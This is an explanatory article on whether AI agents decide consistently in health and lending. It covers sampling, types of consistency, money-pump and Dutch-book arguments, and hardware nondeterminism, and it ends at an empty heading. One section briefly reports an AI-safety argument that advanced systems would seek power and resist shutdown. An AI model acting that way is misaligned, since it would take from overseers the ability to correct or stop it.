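# Consistency of AI agents' decisions in health, finance and other high-stakes uses

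## What does it mean for an AI agent's decisions to be consistent?

An AI system decides consistently when it treats like cases alike, and when its choices agree with one another and with the risks it reports. People now ask such systems about medicines, hospital discharges, loans and investments. If a patient asks twice with the same facts and gets opposite recommendations, she cannot tell which to follow, and a doctor who sees only one will not know about the other. Researchers have studied many failures of this kind, but when Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 in *Consistency in Language Models*, they found no commonly agreed definition of consistency, only several narrow ones that sometimes contradict each other.

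### Models, agents and sampling

Most of these systems run on a large language model (LLM). Developers train an LLM on a huge body of text, and it answers a question by producing one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities, as the University of New Mexico describes in its teaching series on LLMs. It then adds that token to the text, computes new probabilities based on all the text so far, and picks again. This random picking is called sampling, and it is the most obvious reason the same question can get different answers.

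Temperature is the setting that governs how random each draw is. The model first gives every token v a raw score z(v), and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, write it, for a temperature T, as

P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Suppose an answer has reached the words "I would", and only two continuations have any real chance: "restart", with a score of 2, and "wait", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "restart" comes up 73 percent of the time. At 0.5 the figure rises to 88 percent, and at 0.2 to more than 99 percent. At zero the formula breaks down, since it would divide by zero, and the model simply takes the most probable token. Whichever word comes up, the rest of the answer builds on it, so a reply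 that opens with "wait" will usually go on to list reasons for waiting.

Real Python, a website for programmers, warns that a temperature of zero will not make results fully deterministic. Small numerical differences in the computation still cause a little variation. Users of some recent models also cannot freely choose the temperature. According to Real Python, Anthropic rejects any value except 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. On GPT-5.4, developers can set the temperature only if they also set the model's reasoning effort to "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*.

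An agent is an AI system that chooses actions, often over several steps and with tools, rather than only giving one answer. A hospital's agent might open a patient's record, look up a guideline, and draft a drug order. An LLM typically produces the text that names each action, so every step involves sampling.

### One patient and five kinds of consistency

Mrs. Lind, an invented patient, is 71 and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. She takes the blood thinner apixaban to prevent a stroke. Two days ago doctors found a bleeding stomach ulcer and sealed the vessel. She feels well and wants to go home, and she asks an AI agent whether to restart apixaban today or wait. Restarting raises the chance of another bleed, but waiting leaves her at risk of a stroke.

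Her case follows one that Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) put to six models in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*. They chose cases on which guidelines give limited direction and doctors are known to differ. There are decent reasons on both sides. The models that favoured restarting cited the sealed vessel, and those that favoured waiting cited the time an ulcer needs to heal.

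One kind of consistency is *repeatability*, which is agreement between a system's answers when the input, model and settings are all the same. The US Food and Drug Administration, in draft guidance that Shyr and colleagues adopt, defines it as "the closeness of agreement of repeated measurements taken under the same conditions". The agent fails if it tells Mrs. Lind "restart today" and then, when she pastes the identical question into a new session, tells her "wait a week". Landon and colleagues saw such reversals in some models, and the repeated cancer-treatment queries in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* suggest that they still occur in newer ones. A tester has to decide beforehand what counts as the same answer. Landon and colleagues scored "I would definitely" and "I would lean toward" as the same recommendation, which is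 reasonable if only the drug order matters, but too generous if the patient will weigh how confident the advice sounds.

*Framing invariance* means giving the same decision when the same facts are described in different but equivalent words. Suppose an agent recommends restarting when the question says that 95 of 100 patients like Mrs. Lind do not bleed again, but recommends waiting when it says that 5 of 100 do. The agent's decision then depends on the wording. Novikova and colleagues call the general property semantic consistency and write it as f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y mean the same. In practice, it is hard to judge whether two prompts mean the same. Shyr and colleagues, for example, also measure what they call reproducibility by instructing the model to reason in five different styles, including an intuitive one and one based on explicit probabilities. A change of answer between styles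 may be worrying, but an instruction to reason differently is more than a paraphrase.

An agent has *counterfactual consistency* if its decision stays the same when one fact that should not matter changes. Suppose Mrs. Lind's record gives her race as white and the agent recommends restarting. If someone changes only that entry to Black and the agent then recommends waiting, it fails the test. Changing her age would not test this, because age affects the risk of both strokes and bleeds. Whoever runs the test must therefore first decide which features should be irrelevant, which is a medical and moral judgement.

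The next kind, *coherence among choices*, concerns several decisions taken together. Give the agent three options, two at a time: restart today, restart in one week, restart in two weeks. It prefers today to one week, one week to two weeks, and two weeks to today. Each answer may look sensible alone, but together they go round in a circle and leave Mrs. Lind with no best option. The agent has violated *transitivity*, the requirement that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. (Novikova and colleagues use "transitive consistency" for something else, namely that a model which infers Y from X and Z from Y should also infer Z from X.)

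Because sampled answers vary, researchers also need a version of the requirement that applies to how often an agent makes each choice. If an agent chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, *strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, an agent that picks today over one week in 80 percent of runs, and one week over two weeks in 60 percent, should pick today over two weeks in at least 80 percent. A rate of 65 percent would violate the requirement, even though the agent's majority choices do not form a cycle.

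Coherent choices also satisfy the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the choice between two options does not change when a third is added or removed. An agent violates this condition if it recommends today over a one-week delay but switches to the one-week delay when a two-week delay is also offered.

The last kind of consistency is *belief-action coherence*, agreement between the probabilities a system reports and the decisions it takes. The usual standard is expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that waiting a week adds a 1 percent chance of a stroke, that restarting today adds a chance p of another bleed, and that Mrs. Lind counts a bleed as 1 unit of harm and a stroke as 5. The expected harm is then p from restarting and 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 from waiting, so she should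 restart if p is below 5 percent and wait if it is above. An agent that reports a bleeding risk of 8 percent but recommends restarting lacks belief-action coherence.

An agent can also be inconsistent by changing its reported probability when only the stakes have changed. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) distinguishes this error from choosing an action that does not follow from the reported probability. Suppose the agent puts Mrs. Lind's bleeding risk at 3 percent, then at 8 percent once she mentions that she dreads another bleed. The agent has let her fear change its estimate, even though her fear does not affect the risk. The paper also points out that no action is justified until someone states the utilities. If Mrs. Lind had never said how she compares strokes with bleeds, neither recommendation would have contradicted a reported risk of 8 percent.

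This standard is strict, and Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose a looser one in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They ask whether a "near-rational" decision maker, whose choices may include some randomness, could have believed the reported probabilities and still acted as the model did. On either standard, inconsistency seems to depend on the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes weaker models that depart from both their reported probabilities and their instructions, and finds this largely absent in the strongest models.

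A bank's lending decision can go wrong in the same ways. An applicant asks to borrow $10,000, and the agent approves the file on one run and refuses it on the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that this sort of reversal erodes users' trust. The agent approves him when the file lists 57 of 60 past payments as on time, but refuses him when it lists 3 of 60 as late. It also refuses him after someone changes only his race. It ranks a $10,000 loan above a $5,000 loan, the $5,000 loan above a refusal, and a refusal above the $10,000 loan. Or it prefers $5,000 to $10,000 until a $15,000 option is added, and then picks $10,000. If the bank earns $1,500 when he repays and loses $10,000 when he defaults, lending is profitable on average only if the chance of default is below about 13 percent (1,500 divided by 11,500), yet the agent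 reports a 20 percent chance and approves the loan.

### Passing one test and failing another

A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. An agent that recommends waiting whenever the word "bleed" appears in the question, and restarting whenever it does not, is perfectly repeatable but fails framing invariance. An agent that tosses a fair coin for every patient often contradicts itself, but it recommends restarting half the time whatever the wording or the patient's race. An agent can also produce the same circular ranking on every run. Finally, an agent might report a bleeding risk of 3 percent and recommend restarting, then report 8 percent on the next run and recommend waiting. It has belief-action coherence, because both recommendations follow from the reported risk, but neither its estimate nor its advice is repeatable.

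Variation between identical runs can affect the results of the other tests, though. If an agent changes its recommendation in four runs out of ten when the question stays the same, then one "restart" under the old wording and one "wait" under the new wording don't show that the wording made a difference. The tester has to ask many times under each wording and compare the proportions. Tests that change a person's race or look for circular rankings need the same repetition. Some evidence in this field is weaker than it looks because researchers put each version of a question to the model only once.

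### Consistent, correct, and rightly different

None of the five properties guarantees a good decision. An agent that told every patient in Mrs. Lind's position to give up blood thinners for life would be repeatable and unaffected by wording or race, but many of those patients would have preventable strokes. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, define consistency separately from correctness, so that a model can be consistently wrong, or accurate on average but unstable from one run to the next. Where a question has one right answer, though, a system must be repeatable to get it right every time.

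There may be no single right answer for Mrs. Lind, which is a large part of why consistency attracts attention in medicine. Nobody can score the agent's advice against an answer key, but anyone can check whether it stays the same. People may then be tempted to use consistency as a proxy for the quality of the advice.

An agent's advice should sometimes change. If Mrs. Lind's blood count drops overnight, she may be bleeding again, and the agent should reconsider. It should also reconsider if her wishes change. Suppose she decides that a stroke would be only twice as bad as a bleed. The expected harm from waiting falls to 0.02, and the threshold drops from 5 percent to 2 percent. An agent that reports a bleeding risk of 3 percent should then switch from "restart" to "wait", even though the risk is the same. The five definitions rule out variation without a relevant difference in the facts or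 in what the patient cares about.

Doctors vary too. Shyr and colleagues accept that clinicians may reasonably reach different conclusions about the same patient, but they see an important difference in clinicians' ability to explain their reasoning and put the disagreement in context. An agent that splits six to four on a close call may be reflecting real uncertainty, and Landon and colleagues compare the ambiguity in the models' answers with the ambiguity among clinicians. But Mrs. Lind asks only once, so she receives just one of the possible recommendations and can't know that the call was close unless the agent tells her. Variation is welcome in other uses, and Novikova and colleagues mention brainstorming and other work that calls for originality.

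### Single answers and longer tasks

All of the examples so far end in one recommendation, and most studies likewise ask a question and compare the answers. Novikova and colleagues found that a slim majority of consistency studies use standard language tasks, most commonly question answering, summarisation, drawing inferences from a text, and reasoning. Fewer studies test agents that act over many steps, and results from single answers may not carry over to these agents. If the hospital's agent opens Mrs. Lind's latest blood test on one run and skips it on the next, the two runs will base their decisions on different facts, and that small early difference can lead to a different drug order.

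Tests of agents also tend to focus on the average success rate, according to Rabanser and colleagues, and that average does not measure consistency. An agent that fails the same two tasks out of ten every time has an average of 80 percent, and so does an agent that fails each of the ten tasks at random one time in five. A hospital could avoid giving the first agent the two tasks it fails, but it could not predict which tasks the second would fail. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure three things across repeated runs: whether the agent succeeds or fails each time (outcome consistency), whether it takes similar actions in a similar order (trajectory consistency), and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money (resource consistency). They treat stability under rewording as a separate property. Trajectory matters even when the outcome is stable, because if one run checked the patient's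 kidney function and another did not, an auditor would have trouble saying what procedure the hospital is relying on. Measuring outcome consistency requires a definition of success, and in a case like Mrs. Lind's the doctors may disagree about that.

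## Why should a decision maker be consistent at all?

Suppose an agent tells Mrs. Lind to restart apixaban today and tells the next patient, whose record matches hers in every relevant way, to wait a week. Most people will feel that something has gone wrong, but it is hard to say what, since both answers may be defensible. Decision theorists have usually replied that an inconsistent decision maker can end up with a sure loss that it could have avoided. Hospitals and banks also have reason to want consistency because they owe similar people similar treatment, and because they cannot check a system whose behaviour in tests poorly predicts its behaviour afterwards. The argument from sure losses has the largest literature and is also the most contested.

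### Four axioms and a theorem

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem behind the expected utility standard. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so "restart today" is a lottery over a second bleed, a stroke and an uneventful recovery. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, where p lies strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

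- *Completeness*: for any X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both hold, it is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

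An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u gives every outcome o a number such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

Σ P_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ P_Y(o) u(o),

where P_X(o) is the probability of o in lottery X. Such an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

The proof also shows how to assign utilities. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, the utility is the chance of winning a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent likes exactly as much as that outcome. Mrs. Lind counts a stroke as five times as bad as a bleed, so if recovery gets 1 and a stroke gets 0, a bleed gets 0.8. Waiting carries a 1 percent chance of a stroke, so its expected utility is 0.99. Restarting carries an 8 percent chance of a bleed, so its expected utility is 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.984. She should therefore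 wait, as she should when the calculation is done in units of harm.

Independence is the axiom that people most often want to reject. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Both preferences seem natural. Yet the second pair is only the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into each side, so under independence the preference should not flip. (Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a different condition, about adding an option to the menu.)

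The theorem doesn't specify what an agent should want, so an agent that preferred strokes to good health could satisfy all four axioms. Researchers can test whether a system satisfies them, and *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that language models do so more often when they reason before answering. But neither the theorem nor a test score is a reason to satisfy the axioms, so decision theorists use money pumps to argue for them.

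### The money pump

Suppose an AI agent manages a customer's savings. It prefers fund A to fund B, B to C, and C to A, in each case by enough to pay a $1 fee to switch. The customer holds A. A broker offers C in exchange for A and a dollar, and the agent accepts. The broker then offers B for C and a dollar, and finally A for B and a dollar, and the agent accepts both times. The customer now holds fund A again but is $3 poorer, and the broker can repeat the same three swaps.

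The philosophers Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published an early argument of this kind in 1955, and Gustafsson opens his book with a version set in that year. A professor can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate at $5,500 or an assistant at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because a $500 difference in pay matters less to him than prestige, but he prefers assistant to full because the difference is $1,000. His preferences form a circle, and a dean charges him $20 for each change of contract. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people made circular choices among gambles in which each had a slightly larger prize than the next and a slightly smaller chance of winning. They took the larger prize when two gambles were close together, but the better odds when they were far apart.

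This argument is incomplete, because the agent loses $3 only by treating each offer as if it were the last. If it knows the whole series in advance, it can reason backwards. It would pay to get A back at the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with A and $3 less. Refusing the second would leave it with C and $1 less, which it prefers. It can therefore accept the first offer and refuse the second, having paid $1 for a fund it prefers to A. If the agent doesn't know which offers are coming, its loss may reflect the broker's better information rather than a fault in its preferences.

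Gustafsson fixes this problem by changing the order of the offers. The broker first asks for $1 to go away. If the agent refuses, he will offer B for A at no charge, and if it refuses that too, he will offer C for A at no charge. The agent again reasons backwards. At the last offer it would take C, since it prefers C to A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first offer is then a choice between A with $1 less and B. The agent prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so it pays. It knew the full series of offers, yet it spent a dollar to keep A when it could have kept A for free by refusing all three. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the agent pays over $1 million.

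A similar trick works on the person with the million-dollar preferences. Suppose he holds a ticket with a one-in-three chance of $3 million, decided in two stages. The ticket has a two-in-three chance of surviving the first draw, and if it does, a coin toss decides between $3 million and nothing. Before the toss, a dealer will offer him $1 million for certain in its place, and he knows he will accept. His ticket therefore amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which he likes less than a one-in-three chance of $3 million. So he pays the dealer a small fee now to withdraw the later offer, although he could refuse it for free when it came.

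### Sticking to a plan

An obvious response is that the agent should make a plan and keep to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks why an agent could not look at the whole series at the start, decide to refuse everything, and then do so.

Gustafsson thinks that sticking to a plan fails as a defence of circular preferences, however it is interpreted. When the last offer arrives, the agent prefers C to A, so keeping A as planned means choosing against its own preference. If adopting the plan changes that preference, the agent escapes the money pump only by giving up its circular preferences, which counts against them. If the plan instead makes it impossible to accept later offers, the agent had an extra option, binding itself in advance, that the original problem did not include.

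This argument is persuasive about rationality, but less so as a prediction of how a built system will behave. A bank can add a rule that makes the agent refuse every paid swap among the three funds, and the customer will keep her $3 whether or not the agent is rational. But the rule doesn't determine which fund she should hold. The agent still ranks the three in a circle, so it leaves her with whichever one she already owned.

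### When is a circle really a circle?

Some preferences seem circular only because the options aren't described fully enough. In an example Gustafsson discusses, someone prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. Staying home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. Staying home is therefore two different outcomes, and the preferences aren't circular.

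An agent advising Mrs. Lind could similarly be justified in moving from "today" to "one week" when her surgeon includes a two-week delay among the options. The longer option may be evidence that the ulcer looked worse than the notes suggest.

An agent can always excuse circular choices by drawing finer distinctions between the options. If "fund A when I could have kept it for free" counts as a different outcome from fund A, no series of choices can be inconsistent. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This rules out the easy excuses, but it requires a prior view about which differences a rational agent may care about. Anyone who tests an AI agent for circular choices needs such a view too.

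### Will anyone ever make these offers?

Mrs. Lind will never meet a broker who charges her to swap one discharge date for another. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because an agent's rationality should not depend on its luck in avoiding brokers. He says his argument does not aim to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects.

But a hospital manager wants to know about bad effects, and she can reasonably ignore the argument if it shows only that an agent would lose money in a situation that never arises. She should worry more if the agent gives advice repeatedly and somebody acts on it each time. A savings agent that keeps moving money around its circle of funds pays trading costs each time, even if no broker is exploiting it. A patient who asks every morning and is told "restart", then "stop", then "restart" may take on some of the risk of bleeding and some of the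 risk of a stroke without getting the full benefit of either course.

### The Dutch book

Probabilities can be inconsistent too, and the corresponding argument is the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a probability of 60 percent and no rain 60 percent as well. By its own estimate, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth $60, and so is a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for $120, exactly one pays out, and the agent loses $20 whatever the weather. If the agent had given each possibility 40 percent, the bookmaker could have bought both tickets from it for $80, and the agent would again have lost $20 because it would owe $100 on one of them.

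The argument goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote that someone with incoherent degrees of belief could have "a book made against him by a cunning better" (quoted in *The Next Swan*). The mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the argument in the 1930s. According to *Dutch Book Arguments* (Vineberg, 2016), Ramsey mentioned the point only in passing, and philosophers still dispute what he meant to prove by it.

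One difficulty is that an agent does not have to bet. A cautious agent could report 60 percent for both outcomes and refuse both tickets. A language model that answers a question with "60 percent" has not agreed to buy anything, and it may not act on the figure. Some philosophers therefore treat the sure loss as a symptom of the agent putting two different values on the same thing. The two tickets together are certain to pay $100, and the agent values them at $120.

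This reading makes the argument more useful in medicine, where no one is placing bets. Suppose that when asked about bleeding, an agent gives Mrs. Lind an 8 percent chance of bleeding again, but when asked about staying well, it gives her a 96 percent chance of not bleeding. These figures add up to 104 percent, and the agent's advice can depend on which question her doctor asks. If she should wait to restart when her risk is above 5 percent, the first answer means she should wait, while the second implies a risk of 4 percent and means she should restart.

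Dutch book arguments, however, restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. An agent with coherent probabilities could still rank its funds in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Must an agent rank everything?

An agent that always has to choose can still have incomplete preferences, because choosing between two things is not the same as ranking them. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) gives the example of an agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg plus the dollar. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

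Mrs. Lind may well have such a gap. She may find the risks of a stroke and a bleed so different that a slightly lower risk of bleeding would not settle her choice. An agent that ranked every option would have to invent a preference for her.

The simplest attempt to rule out such gaps with a money pump starts with an agent that holds the egg. The agent may swap the egg for the album, since it does not prefer the egg, and may then swap the album for the egg with a dollar less. It has then lost a dollar, but its preferences did not require either swap, and it could have kept the album.

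Gustafsson therefore designs a series that is meant to force the loss. The agent holds the egg and knows that a dealer will make up to four offers, moving on only if it refuses:

1. The agent keeps the egg, pays $1 and the dealer leaves.
2. The agent keeps the egg, pays $2 and the dealer leaves.
3. The agent swaps the egg for the album.
4. The agent swaps the egg for the album and pays $1.

The agent could accept or refuse the fourth offer, so it might end up with the album and a dollar less. To be safe, it would take the album at the third offer, since refusing could not lead to anything it prefers to the album. So its choice at the second offer is between the egg with $2 less and the album, and it could choose either. This means that refusing the first offer might leave it with the egg and $2 less, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the egg with $1 less. It therefore accepts the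 first offer and pays the dollar, even though refusing all four offers would have cost it nothing.

Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. An agent that has refused to pay $1 to keep the egg will not pay $2, and it will not pay a dollar for the album after refusing it for free. It can safely refuse all four offers and keep the egg. Thornley argues that, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming, this policy never makes it act against a preference and only guides it where its preferences don't settle the choice.

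Gustafsson would object that an option the agent has already turned down is gone, and that a rational agent should consider only the options it still has. Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about whether an agent may use its past choices to decide when its present preferences don't settle the matter. Thornley's view seems stronger when the question is how a machine will behave, because a developer can build the policy in and the agent loses nothing by following it.

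### The dispute over coherence arguments

Thornley wrote his post to attack an argument about advanced AI. Many writers on AI safety had claimed that certain "coherence theorems" show that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility risks choosing options that are worse in some respect and better in none. They argued that sufficiently advanced systems will avoid such choices and will therefore maximise expected utility. Many then inferred that the systems would probably seek power and resist being shut down.

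According to Thornley, no theorem shows that an agent who fails to maximize expected utility is open to avoidable losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links their axioms to expected utility but does not mention avoidable losses. Dutch book arguments concern only beliefs. The often-cited complete class theorem does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The remaining arguments, money pumps, rest on assumptions that someone can reasonably deny.

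He also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they fail without it. He is right about the axioms in their full strength. But the savings agent is still open to criticism, because Gustafsson's argument against circles of strict preference does not assume completeness. Neither does his argument against the man who prefers a sure million in one pair of lotteries and the long shot in the other.

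Readers disagreed with Thornley, some of them sharply. One critic, commenting under the post, called the title plainly wrong and wanted a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of reaching the same conclusion. The disagreement is partly about words, since the theorems Thornley lists are real and do concern some kind of coherence. johnswentworth (2024) responded more constructively in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, proving a result for a small world in which each action completely determines what happens next. Decisions in a hospital, however, have uncertain outcomes. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already defended the more modest claim that such arguments give a reason to expect pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. That claim doesn't need a theorem with no exceptions, so it may well hold despite Thornley's objection.

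### Advising thousands of people

A bank can lose money through inconsistency even if nobody tries to exploit it and its agent has no circular preferences. Suppose the agent's standard for approving a loan drifts from one run to the next, so that it approves an applicant with a 20 percent chance of default and refuses another with a 10 percent chance. If the bank earns $1,500 on a loan that is repaid and loses $10,000 on a default, the approved loan loses $800 on average, and the refused one would have earned $350. Reversing the two decisions would have made the bank $1,150 better off on average with the same number of loans. This version of the sure-loss argument is much harder to reject than the money pump, since it needs only two cases and a bank that dislikes defaults. The losses are averages, though, so the bank might be lucky with any particular pair.

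Fairness is a reason to be consistent even when the decision maker loses nothing by being inconsistent. If two loan applicants have identical files and each has a default risk of about 13 percent, the point at which the bank breaks even, then approving one and refusing the other doesn't change the bank's expected profit. But if the refused applicant asks why, the bank can't name any difference between him and the approved applicant that explains the decision.

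A hospital with one bed and two equally sick patients may fairly toss a coin, because it cannot help both. The bank could lend to both applicants, and an agent can give the same advice to every patient in Mrs. Lind's position, so it is harder to justify treating them differently by saying that they all had the same chance. A random answer is easier to defend if Mrs. Lind's options are equally good, but then the agent should tell her that they are.

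Fairness is a reason for only some kinds of consistency. It supports repeatability, framing invariance and counterfactual consistency, but it gives little reason for transitivity or for making decisions that follow from reported risks. A bank that refused everyone would treat like cases alike, and so would an agent that ranked Mrs. Lind's options in the same circle for every patient.

Consistency also makes a system easier to test. Suppose an agent gives dangerous advice on a certain kind of record in one run out of 50. A tester who tries such a record once will miss the problem 98 percent of the time. With 50 runs she still misses it about 36 percent of the time, and she needs 149 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If the agent always gave the same answer to that record, one run would be enough. Testing can work without identical answers, but the agent must give each answer at a stable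 rate. An agent that splits 60 to 40 between two answers every month is easier to check than one that splits 60 to 40 this month and 90 to 10 the next.

Consistency also affects how many patients an agent's mistakes reach. Suppose 1,000 patients all ought to restart their blood thinner. An agent that recommends waiting in 40 percent of cases gives about 400 of them the wrong advice, while a perfectly consistent agent gives it to all of them or none. A hospital that makes its agent more consistent without checking which recommendation it settles on could therefore cause more patients to get the wrong advice. But if the agent is wrong every time, a doctor who knows the right answer will catch the error with the first patient she reviews.

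## Why does one model give different answers to the same question?

Sampling is the usual reason a model answers the same question differently on two runs. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can also change the answer, even at a temperature of zero, and over weeks or months the provider may replace the model. Some errors never show up as disagreement between runs because the model makes them every time.

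### A close call between two words

Suppose a doctor asks a model whether to treat a suspected infection now or wait for the lab result, and the answer depends on one token, "treat" or "wait". The model gives "treat" a score 0.4 higher than "wait". With only two candidates, the temperature formula reduces to

P(treat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4/T)).

At a temperature of 1, the model answers "treat" about 60 percent of the time and "wait" about 40 percent. The chance that two runs give different answers is therefore 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 percent. Halving the temperature to 0.5 changes the split to about 69 to 31, but two runs still disagree 43 percent of the time. A developer would have to lower the temperature to 0.1 to bring disagreement below 4 percent.

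The gap between the scores matters just as much. If it were 4 instead of 0.4, two runs at a temperature of 1 would disagree less than 4 percent of the time. So with the same settings, a model can be very consistent on easy questions and close to a coin toss on hard ones. This is a problem in medicine because doctors are most likely to want a second opinion on close calls.

### Rounding errors at temperature zero

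At temperature zero the model should answer "treat" every time, because "treat" has the higher score. But the scores can shift slightly between runs. An LLM computes them from a huge number of sums, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition, because computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. For example, a computer that keeps three digits can get two different results when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

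Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point to GPUs, the chips that run most LLMs, to explain why the order of calculations changes between two identical requests. A GPU does many calculations in parallel, and their order can vary. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He argues that this explanation misses the main cause. A GPU that multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

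One proposed explanation is batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software divides up the sums differently depending on the number of requests. A busy server may therefore add the same numbers in a different order from a quiet one. As a result, the answer a doctor receives can change with the number of other people using the service, even though none of their text enters her request.

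Thinking Machines Lab tested this by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to code that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses matched, which is strong evidence that batching was the cause. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result. In 50 trials with mixed batches, the normal software gave up to 18 different outputs, while a deterministic version gave only one.

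Both tests counted different texts, but different texts can express the same decision. Feynman was born in Queens, which is in New York City, so neither version would mislead a reader. But the variation can also change the substance of an answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same test, at temperature zero, varied by double-digit percentages between runs. It lists further causes of variation, including different GPU models and updates to drivers and software libraries.

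### How a small difference grows

Rounding errors are tiny, so they change the chosen token only when the top two are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case at temperature zero in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" had 46.64 percent, so the model output "have".

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) examines how erratically a model chooses between two nearly tied tokens. The researchers adjusted a model's numerical representation of a prompt until the top two tokens were nearly level, then changed it in steps of a ten-billionth. About 16 percent of neighbouring points had different top tokens. Because the researchers constructed the tie, this figure does not measure how often ties occur. On ordinary prompts, most of the tiny steps they tried had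 no measurable effect.

One changed token can affect the rest of the answer because the model bases every later token partly on it. Suppose Mrs. Lind's agent reasons at length before advising her. In one run it starts with the sealed vessel, then considers her risk of a stroke and concludes "restart". In the other it starts with the date of the bleed, then considers how long ulcers take to heal and concludes "wait".

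Two runs of a model are also more likely to diverge when the reasoning is long. If they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing different tokens at each step, the chance that they still match is about 37 percent after 1,000 tokens, but less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, can easily produce 10,000 tokens.

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One was a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answer to a given problem varied by about 9,000 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size that does not reason at length,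 the figures were 1.7 points and 211 tokens.

The 9-point variation probably makes the inconsistency look worse than it is, because the test has only 30 questions and a single answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On MATH500, a larger set, the reasoning model's accuracy varied by only 1 point, even though more than 90 percent of its responses diverged somewhere. Either most of the diverging chains of reasoning led to the same answer, or changes from wrong to right nearly cancelled out changes from right to wrong.

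None of these experiments followed an agent through a multi-step task, where a changed token can also lead to a different tool call. Islam and colleagues suspect that rounding causes many failures in systems of cooperating agents, but they did not test this. Rabanser and colleagues observe that researchers tend to treat rounding as an isolated problem instead of as one symptom of unreliable agents.

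### Settings that users can no longer change

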